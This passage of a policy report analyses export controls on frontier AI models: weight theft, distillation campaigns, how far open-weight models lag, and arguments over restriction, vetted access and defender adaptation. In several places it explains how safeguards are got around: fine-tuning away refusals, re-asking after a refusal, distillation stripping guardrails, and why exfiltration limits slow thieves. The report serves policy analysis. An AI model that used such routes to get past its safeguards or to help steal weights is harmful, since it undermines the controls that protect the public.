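Hosted models resemble these programs least, because their developers can shut them off. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of the June order. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* relays a report that officials acted partly because they suspected that a group linked to China had gained access. Any such group would have lost access along with everyone else, whereas a foreign government with a copy of PGP could keep using it whatever Washington decided.

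An open-weight frontier model can be copied almost as easily as PGP, but is much harder to run. Suppose a model has 2.4 trillion parameters, like the largest Qwen model, and each takes one byte to store. The file is then 2.4 terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, downloading it takes

$$\frac{2.4 \times 10^{12} \times 8}{10^{9}} = 19{,}200 \text{ seconds},$$

or a little over five hours. Merely holding the weights in memory takes 30 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Someone who downloads the model may therefore have to rent computing power from a company that can ask questions, and PGP's users never faced such a check. This difference disappears for small models. The largest protein model in Maiwald's experiments had 3 billion parameters, which at two bytes each is 6 gigabytes, small enough for a good laptop.

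Age also matters more for AI models than for encryption software. A sound encryption method can protect messages for decades, so a foreigner who obtained one in 1991 had little need for the next American version. AI models improve quickly, and an attacker with last year's model may be well behind defenders with this year's. Delaying the release of weights for a year could therefore be worthwhile even if they eventually spread, as long as defenders use the time to fix their software. A delay is worth less in biology, because people can't be protected from disease as readily as software can be fixed.

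The gun-file clause shows that BIS can keep something under the EAR after publication by writing a special exception, and BIS could try the same for certain model weights. But the clause works as a legal definition because a gun file does one thing, while a clause for weights would again have to rely on proxies such as size or rank. Even with such a clause, a developer outside American jurisdiction could post an equally capable model.

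## Does copying defeat controls on AI models?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take back the copies, so a later control on them does little. A control on a hosted model can work for longer, but becomes less useful as other developers build models that are just as good. In 2026, most estimates put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

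Other people can acquire a model's abilities in four ways.

| Route | What they get | What it costs them | Which control can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | The complete weights | A download, then chips to run the model | A decision or rule before release |
| Theft | The complete weights, without the provider's classifiers | A break-in or a disloyal employee, then chips | The developer's security, and criminal law |
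| Distillation | Answers to train their own model on | Many accounts and questions, then training | The provider's checks on accounts and traffic |
| Independent development | No part of the model | Researchers, data and a great deal of computing | Controls on chips and other inputs |

### Moving and running a terabyte

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. A line carrying one gigabit ($10^{9}$ bits) per second can move it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Real files are similar in size. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives a size of about 1.56 terabytes for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. The same line would move that file in about three and a half hours.

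The size of the file gives a developer some protection against theft. If the computers that hold the weights can send out no more than 10 megabits a second, a thief needs more than nine days to copy a terabyte, and security staff have that long to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025.

Whoever has the file still needs enough chips to hold the weights in memory. One terabyte of weights fills 13 H100s, but newer chips hold more. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* lists 288 gigabytes for Nvidia's Rubin and 144 for Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT. Four Rubins or seven Ascends could therefore hold the terabyte.

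Six chips with 288 gigabytes each could hold Kimi K3's weights, but the chips also need memory for each conversation, and vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs at least eight. A configuration published by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more, presumably to serve many users at once. Assuming each chip rents for $5 an hour, eight would cost about $29,000 a month. A successful ransomware gang could afford that, though few hobbyists would pay it.

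Most people who use a large open-weight model don't have to rent chips, because hosting companies run it and charge by the token. AISI estimated that one attempt at its 32-step network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

A thief can't rely on this market, since no reputable company would openly host a stolen Claude. Hardware is therefore a bigger obstacle to using stolen weights than to using published ones. But it would hardly stop a large foreign government, which has its own data centres.

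People who want to run a model on a single chip have to accept a weaker one. In Mozilla's September figures, the best open model that fits on one chip scored 23 points below the top, and the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below. A lag measured on a hosted copy of the largest open model therefore understates how far behind single-chip users are.

### Stealing the weights

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls models the "crown jewels" of the leading AI companies. She considers stealing a model, a file of several terabytes, difficult but possible. The thief would get all of the model's abilities, including those the provider withholds from customers, but not the classifiers, which would stay on the provider's servers.

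Toner lists three thefts from the industry. In 2023, someone broke into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of economic espionage for taking secrets, mostly about the company's AI chips. In the spring, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading laboratories.

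None of these thefts involved a leading model's weights, but the Mercor hackers moved four times as much data as the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take up. Weights have leaked before. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, is the usual standard for this kind of security. It defines five security levels, each by the strongest attack that a developer at that level could probably stop. The last column gives RAND's rough estimate of the effort such an attack would take.

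| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | A hundred experts, a year, $10 million |
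| 5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority | A thousand experts, several years, $1 billion |

RAND found in 2024 that leading companies could make many security improvements immediately, but that resisting the more sophisticated attackers would take large investments over a longer period. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much progress the companies have made since, because the companies publish little that can be checked. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That aim is close to RAND's third level, but outsiders could not test whether Anthropic had met it.

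Security at that level leaves a gap in export controls. The June order on Anthropic's models was issued partly out of fear that foreign military intelligence would obtain them. An intelligence agency capable of a level 4 or 5 attack might steal the weights without opening an account, and a licence requirement would not prevent the theft.

### Distillation

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on distillation. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through more than 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. OpenAI and Google made similar accusations early in 2026. In testimony to a House committee, Mahmood describes a memo in which OpenAI accused Chinese companies of creating fraudulent accounts and training models on the answers they obtained.

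Anthropic's totals come to about 670 exchanges per account. A programmer who asks 30 questions a day reaches that number in a little over three weeks. A usage limit on each account would therefore do little against such a campaign unless it also restricted ordinary customers. The provider has to recognise that thousands of accounts belong together, for instance because they ask similar questions or pay in the same way. Toner warns that stricter measures are likely to flag legitimate customers too.

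The US government took up the issue in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He said it can also strip away guardrails. The State Department then sent a cable naming the same three companies that Anthropic named, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

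On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory. MeriTalk reports that the advisory added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list and accused the six companies of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that it also described which American models each company had targeted and how each disguised its requests.

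Such details help providers find the accounts, but naming a company does not stop it from copying models. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would worry the Chinese laboratories. Providers' own measures may have achieved more. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and providers increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is valuable training material. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with the loss of access to this reasoning.

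Nobody has publicly shown how much ability these campaigns transferred. The September advisory treated distillation as central to the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Toner, writing in April, thought it gave them some benefit but was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She also pointed out that distillation cannot copy a whole model. It supplies training data to a company that must still design and train its own model.

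The volume of data does not settle the disagreement. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (an assumption), they would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.3 per cent of a training set of ten trillion. But a model can learn far more per token from a strong model's worked solutions than from ordinary web pages, so even a small share could make a large difference. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled answers and compare the two versions. The Chinese companies are best placed to run this test and have little reason to publish the results.

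The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly at writing exploits. This would make sense if Moonshot had relied on hosted models whose safeguards block such requests, because a model can't learn from answers its developer never received. In that case, a provider that withholds weapons help from its customers also keeps it out of distilled copies. However, Moonshot may instead have had less computing power or less suitable training data.

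### Building an equal model

A company can also reach the same level through its own research, which controls on a particular American model cannot prevent. Toner estimates that training a leading model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and also requires an excellent team and months of work. But several companies outside the United States can afford it. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems.

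These companies have plenty of talent. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and credits DeepSeek with getting unusually good results from few chips. The companies also learn from abroad. Toner notes that an important training method may fit into a sentence or two, and that researchers take such knowledge with them when they change employers. Computing power is harder for them to get. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has about 16 times as much for AI as China. Chip controls therefore affect this route more than controls on models do.

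### How far behind are open models?

Distillation and independent research both help open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the earliest closed model that scored as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases.

Epoch AI measures this lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, up from three months in an earlier estimate. Mozilla used METR's measurements of the length of tasks models can complete, and estimated a lag of 4.4 months in September.

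CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the company's open-weight model of April 2026. CAISI (2026) scored it on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The method comes from school testing and treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model has ability $\theta$ and a task has difficulty $\delta$, the model's chance of solving it is

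$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}.$$

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. It scored 800 on CAISI's scale, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93 per cent of the time.

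Two months later, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June, and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its general ability matched that of a six-month-old closed model, and its cyber ability matched that of the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's cyber tests of both Chinese models showed a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Barry reported a longer lag for the newer GLM-5.3 in an Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

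| Estimate | Open-weight models | What was measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
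| Mozilla, September 2026 | Leading open models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of how far Kimi K3 lags behind closed models depend on the measure. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. On AISI's simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, about as far as Opus 4.6 had, which suggests a lag of five months. It also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Closed models first completed it in April, so by this measure the lag was only three months.

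K3 did much worse at writing exploits for 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The leading closed models achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 flaws, while K3 never achieved it. A single number of months would not accurately describe K3's lag, because it had nearly caught up on one dangerous task and was far behind on another.

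### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap depends most on the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro appeared to be about two months behind, rather than eight, on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but on CAISI's private software test it scored 44 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.5.

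A developer can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds the same pattern more widely and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private testers may overstate the gap if they run open models through hosting companies that set them up badly. For judging misuse, CAISI's estimate of eight months deserves more weight than DeepSeek's estimate of two, because an attacker also faces problems that nobody trained the model for.

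Benchmarks also change. In early September, the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. By November, the gap was 18 points, with Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 65. The gap widened partly because American models improved and partly because Artificial Analysis had switched to harder tests on which Chinese models did worse.

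Finally, the usual method measures how long ago closed models reached the level open models have now. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Both scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, but Claude Fable 5 had just scored 60. Anyone who wants to restrict Fable 5 needs to know how long open models will take to reach its level, which the 3.4-month figure doesn't measure.

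### How long can a control on one model hold?

Suppose a closed model becomes available, a government restricts it after $d$ months, and an equally capable open-weight model appears after $L$ months. The restriction can keep that level of ability from people who have no access to the closed model for at most

$$L - d$$

months. With $L$ between four and eight, a restriction imposed after two months is useful for two to six. If officials spend another two months deciding, it could be useless from the start.

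This is an upper limit, because a competitor's hosted model may be just as good. By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed AISI's network attack. A government that restricted only one would have left attackers three others to try, and would have depended on those providers' safeguards to stop them. Users may also switch to a weaker open model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the June order, while Fable 5 was switched off for everyone. National Law Review told companies choosing a model that Chinese open-weight models, whatever their shortcomings, don't have "an American off switch".

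For the most dangerous abilities, $L$ may be longer than the averages suggest. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. In December, 80,000 Hours put Chinese models only six and a half months behind across dozens of tests, but still expected China to need some more months to match Mythos Preview. A control on a model with an unusually large jump in ability therefore provides more time than a control on an ordinary improvement.

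Forecasts disagree on whether open models' lag behind closed models will shrink or grow. Mozilla calculated that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its figures stop on 1 September. In November, Tom's Hardware reported that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lost access to rented chips and providers made distillation harder. Z.ai had reportedly already delayed releases for lack of chips. These are early signs, but they suggest that governments can lengthen the lag somewhat by restricting what goes into new models, even though they cannot stop people from copying old ones.

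### What can still be undone

A provider can withdraw a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did in June. Withdrawal ends all further use of the hosted model, including distillation. But the provider cannot take back answers customers have already saved or weights someone has already stolen, so withdrawal works best early.

Even developers that plan to publish their weights often host the model first. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by the 27th, and SemiAnalysis reports that Z.ai planned to wait two weeks before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. Until then, the developer can still change its mind. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on K3, including the completed network attack, four days before the deadline, and Moonshot published the weights anyway. No rule required Moonshot to wait. The American review framework excludes open models, and China's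 draft would license their release almost automatically.

After publication, a government can order a website to delete a model or forbid local companies to host it. This may deter casual users, but it does not remove private copies or models that others have built from the original. Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, have passed a billion downloads, and about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, are based on them.

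Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune away a published model's refusals, though this is often unnecessary. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the July tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and the testers simply asked again. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI notes that this makes no difference to someone who runs the model on their own computers. Filtering hazardous text out of the training data protects a published model for longer than refusals do.

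## Should general capability itself be controlled?

Nobody can recall a copied model, and the filters on hosted models sometimes fail. Some people therefore want governments to restrict the most capable models before release. Others would block only the help with weapons, or give it only to vetted users. Still others would leave models largely alone and protect whatever attackers might target. Most people in the dispute combine several of these measures and disagree about which to rely on most.

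### Restricting the most capable models

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for restriction by comparing AI with weapons of mass destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They would let a dual-use technology spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but want governments to limit its spread if it helps attackers more and its misuse could be catastrophic.

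They put AI that can engineer pathogens or attack critical infrastructure in the restricted group. Under their plan, states would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, help developers keep weights away from terrorists, and test the safeguards on public models. States could also agree to ban the publication of weights for any model that matches an expert virologist. The three think publication may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make a biological weapon.

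That ban is motivated by one ability, virology, but it would keep the whole model unpublished, including its skill at translation and accounting. A developer could avoid the ban only by removing the model's virology knowledge, and the methods for removing it have worked well only in fairly small models.

Two days before the June export order, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed a broader government power in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared leading models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests. Outside evaluators would test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If they found unacceptable risks, the government could "block or deter deployment". Anthropic's accompanying framework of the same name would apply only to models trained with more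 than $10^{25}$ operations, and only if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The limits partly address this criticism because they exempt small companies and would cover Anthropic. But a company that already employs safety testers can meet such rules more easily than a rival that has just crossed the limit. The limits would also exempt small specialised models such as Evo 2.

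A more basic objection is that restrictions become less effective over time. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) distinguishes between controlling the best models of the day and controlling a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox. The best models cost more to train each year, but the cost of matching any given level falls quickly. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a dangerous ability first costs $100 million to train and the cost falls by three quarters each year. It would cost about $390,000 after four years and $24,000 after six. Officials would then have to monitor a great many people rather than a few companies.

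Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to examine anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and want it to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner reads them as wanting to stop proliferation indefinitely, so the two sides may be closer than her title suggests. The length of the restriction still matters, because a government might enforce a two-year restriction through a few large developers, but a twenty-year one would require much more surveillance.

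### Blocking only the help with weapons

A narrower policy would leave general capability unrestricted and block only specific help with weapons. The June dispute ended roughly this way, when a new filter replaced the ban on foreign users. The policy's main attraction is that most lawful users lose little. Anthropic recommends that governments and companies develop safeguards together "so that cyber capabilities can be shared broadly".

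Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor, who helped develop the marginal-risk framework for open models, doubt that a model can tell harmful uses from harmless ones. Their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of a phishing email. The email might only ask someone to open an attachment before a deadline. The harm comes from the attachment, which the attacker need not show the model. A model that refused to write such emails would also have to refuse ordinary office emails.

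They made the same point about biology, where most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general. They wrote that building a model that nobody can misuse is "like trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things".

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede something similar in a footnote. A model can't check whether the person shown in a nude image has consented, but they think refusing all requests for such images is a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing all requests to write emails is hard to justify. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's classifier for nuclear weapons, since few lawful conversations come close to that subject. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much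 lawful work a block would stop, which varies by subject.

The case for controlling general capability also depends on whether developers can separate the dangerous ability from the rest. They can do this fairly well in a hosted model's answers, but much less reliably in its weights. If someone showed that a large model could lose its skill at cyberattacks and still program well, governments would have much less reason to restrict whole models because of cyberattacks. If removal keeps failing in large models, a government that wants to keep the skill from spreading will have to restrict the weights as a whole.

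### Granting access to vetted users

Anthropic and OpenAI already reserve some abilities for vetted users, and some people who want to restrict models support this. Hendrycks and colleagues favour "know-your-customer" checks, like those at banks, so that safeguards don't hold back science. The provider could withdraw access from any vetted user who tried to get round the remaining safeguards.

Governments have considered applying the same idea to whole countries. Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, reported that leaders at the June G7 summit discussed a "trusted partners" scheme. It would let chosen countries or companies outside the United States use the most advanced American models to improve their cyber defences.

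The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the June order partly because no existing law requires AI companies to carry out such checks. It added that nothing in the order stopped an American from forwarding a model's answers to a foreigner. Congress could change the law, and companies already vet some users voluntarily. The second objection is harder to answer because, although someone who receives a forwarded answer can't ask the model follow-up questions, a single working exploit may be all an attacker needs.

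Any vetting scheme excludes some honest applicants, such as a new security firm that is not yet accredited. Trusting whole countries would be cruder still, because it would admit criminals in a listed country such as France and exclude hospital programmers in unlisted ones.

### Strengthening the targets

Narayanan and Kapoor think most defences should be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its answers. For phishing, that means email filters and lists of malicious websites.

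Kapoor and Narayanan developed this argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026. When worms spread across the early internet and did billions of dollars in damage, software companies improved browsers and operating systems, tested code automatically and paid people to report flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs that search for flaws on a scale no human can match have been free to download for years, and defenders made them standard tools. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts try to get past these checks.

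Screening a DNA order works whether the customer used Claude, a Chinese open-weight model or a textbook. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restrictions become less feasible as more companies develop advanced AI, and that they block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. It presents adaptation as a complement to restriction.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that many targets are hard to secure. Power and water companies may leave known flaws unpatched for years because their systems can't stop running or the software's maker has gone out of business. Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. They note that 15-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk again. They also concede that the US government is bad at the patient coordination their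 approach needs.

They would still rather improve ordinary government than rely on restriction, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could suddenly make a restriction ineffective. That is a good reason to start strengthening hospitals' cybersecurity now, but it is less help to a hospital that will still be running old software when attackers get the next model.

### The case for open weights

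The Trump administration argued for open-weight models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It said that start-ups can adapt them without depending on one supplier, that businesses and public bodies can use them on data too sensitive to send to another company, and that academic researchers rely on them. It also said that American open models could become standards abroad. The plan lets developers decide whether to publish their models. The White House testing framework of August 2026 fits this policy, since it reportedly excludes open models.

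*Dependence Day* (French AI and Digital Council, 2026) argues that the trend against open models makes independent audits of AI harder. The council, an advisory body, fears that AI is changing from a mass-market product into a scarce resource that a few companies control.

The main objection to releasing open models is that publication is irreversible. Supporters can answer that if American developers hold back, people will download Chinese models instead. This answer is persuasive when a new model only matches what others have already published. It doesn't apply to the first open model to reach a dangerous ability, because nobody could previously download a model with that ability.

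### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

An attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Suppose a hospital's software has $n$ serious flaws. Defenders fix a share $f$ of them in time, and an attacker has a chance $a$ of finding each one that remains. If these chances are independent, the attacker finds at least one flaw with probability

$$1 - \bigl(1 - (1-f)\,a\bigr)^n.$$

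In an invented example, a hospital has 200 security flaws, and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one left unfixed. If the hospital fixes half of them, the attacker is almost certain to succeed. If it fixes 95 per cent, the attacker succeeds about 63 per cent of the time, and if it fixes 99.9 per cent, about 2 per cent of the time.

A good model can therefore help defenders a lot if they use it to fix nearly all their flaws, but hardly at all if they fix only the easier half. This may be why the two sides draw different lessons from cybersecurity. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that defenders know their own systems better than outsiders do. Hendrycks and colleagues are thinking of power grids, though they agree that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be resilient.

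Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage in biology. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a pathogen multiplies on its own while scientists work on a treatment, and that many viruses have no cure. Kapoor and Narayanan look at an earlier stage, when an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Both accounts can be right, because defenders may have several chances to prevent an attack but few good chances to contain it.

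### What can a delay achieve?

Toner proposes to use the time before a dangerous ability spreads. She calls this time an *adaptation buffer*. It begins when experts can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do and ends when the ability is widely available. If a defender needs $D$ months to prepare and the buffer lasts $B$ months, the defender is exposed for

$$\max(0,\ D - B)$$

months. Suppose the buffer lasts 8 months. A browser maker that needs 3 months is ready in time, a hospital group that needs 14 is exposed for 6 months, and a water company that needs 30 is exposed for 22. If governments delay the spread by another 6 months, the hospital group is ready too, and the water company's exposure falls to 16 months. The delay doesn't help the browser maker, and it is wasted on any defender that never starts preparing. These figures are also invented.

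Toner would lengthen the buffer by having developers delay open releases for a while and by improving tests to detect dangerous abilities sooner. During the buffer, governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure, expand disease monitoring and invest in broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. She offers these as sketches because she is not an expert in either field.

Supporters of restriction want many of the same defenses. Alongside the blocking power it supports, Anthropic wants early detection of outbreaks, stockpiles of protective equipment and the replacement of old software in critical infrastructure. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting advanced models might help in the short run, but think the gap between the best models and widely available ones is "at most a few months". That roughly matches the measured lag of four to eight months. Toner's buffer can be longer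 because it starts when experts foresee an ability, rather than when the first closed model has it.

In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as a sign that the buffer for that ability had already begun. A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan judged the US government's record on resilience underwhelming.

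Toner admits that her strategy could fail. She is pessimistic about our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Someone could also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning.

### Who may decide, and by what process?

Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it does three things:

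- It acts on harm that officials expect and that has not yet occurred.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of government.

Their essay predates the June order, but the order did all three. Officials acted on feared misuse, restricted Anthropic and its customers instead of attackers, and did so by letter. Amodei's proposal would do the first two, but Congress would have to pass it. He also asks for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Voluntary testing before release is much less extraordinary, and Kapoor and Narayanan think it could help by giving defenders more time.

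The R Street Institute considers the June order arbitrary because officials published no criteria and left comparable models, such as GPT-5.5, alone. It warns that any later administration could use the same tool against a company it finds inconvenient. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process if the government is to switch models on and off. Some supporters of stricter regulation also objected. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told DW that the American move was "hasty and uninformed".

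Any standard would have to say what counts as too dangerous. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two approaches. Officials could restrict a model only if it gives adversaries something they can't get elsewhere, which spares American companies controls that achieve little. Or they could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if others have it too. Hoefer takes the second approach seriously because nobody can undo the spread of an ability, and proof that a model offers something new may come too late. But this approach could cover nearly every leading model. He expects officials to drift towards it anyway, because it doesn't require them to know what every other model can do.

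Defenders of quick action can point out that AI changes faster than legislatures act. Amodei makes the same complaint, but he also warns that detailed rules go out of date. From experience with Anthropic's own safety policy, he thinks requirements that turn out to matter little could easily take up 95 per cent of compliance work. A review process would also have to be quick, since the June order ended after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it.

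At the G7 summit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". According to Newsday (2026), he wanted an international forum to set common testing standards. Such a forum could give allies a say in how countries judge a model's danger, but the United States could still order an American company to cut off the allies' access to its models.

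### Who bears the cost?

Restrictions burden developers and their lawful customers, while hospitals, utilities and taxpayers pay for stronger defences. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that defences outside the model "impose a great cost on the rest of society", and think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of it because they profit from AI. They knew of no legal tool that would make developers pay.

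Hendrycks and colleagues suggest presuming a developer partly responsible when someone uses its model to cause great harm, such as by building a weapon of mass destruction. This would burden developers of open-weight models most, because they can't supervise what users do.

The June order also harmed America's allies. At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of such models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist". DW quoted him as warning that his side would not buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". *Making China the elephant in the room* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies as saying that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset".

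*AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the order came as the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American alliance to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. The European Commission accepted that governments may need to act against serious risks, but said they should not discriminate against trusted partners. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the summit that American and European financial systems are interconnected. If so, weaker defences at a bank in Frankfurt could also harm banks in New York.

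Christakis replies in *The Anthropic episode* (2026) that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern, and that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the intention, since the order covered foreigners from every country. But a buyer must still consider whether a supplier's government could cut off access again, whatever its reasons. Fable 5 returned worldwide within weeks, but in September only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

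Exporters worry about the same loss of trust. The administration had created a programme in July 2025 to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said the order showed that the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant" to decision makers. The White House replied that it was balancing innovation with national security. Hoefer told Axios that the order could be a one-off but that companies would still need backup plans.

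How much a control harms science depends on whom it excludes. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting control on weights would make it very difficult for American companies to recruit foreign researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues favour restriction but share this concern. They estimate that Chinese nationals make up at least 10 per cent of researchers at most American AI companies, and think removing them all would drive talent abroad. The French council wants Europe to take this opportunity to attract engineers from other countries.

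### Cyber, biology and nuclear weapons

Cyber defenders need much the same skills as attackers, so withholding a model from everyone also slows the repair of vulnerabilities. This favours giving defenders access first and widening it later, at least for software that its makers can patch within months. Power grids and hospitals might need a longer delay before access widens. A model can carry out an attack by itself, so defenders have few physical steps to watch between the model's output and the harm.

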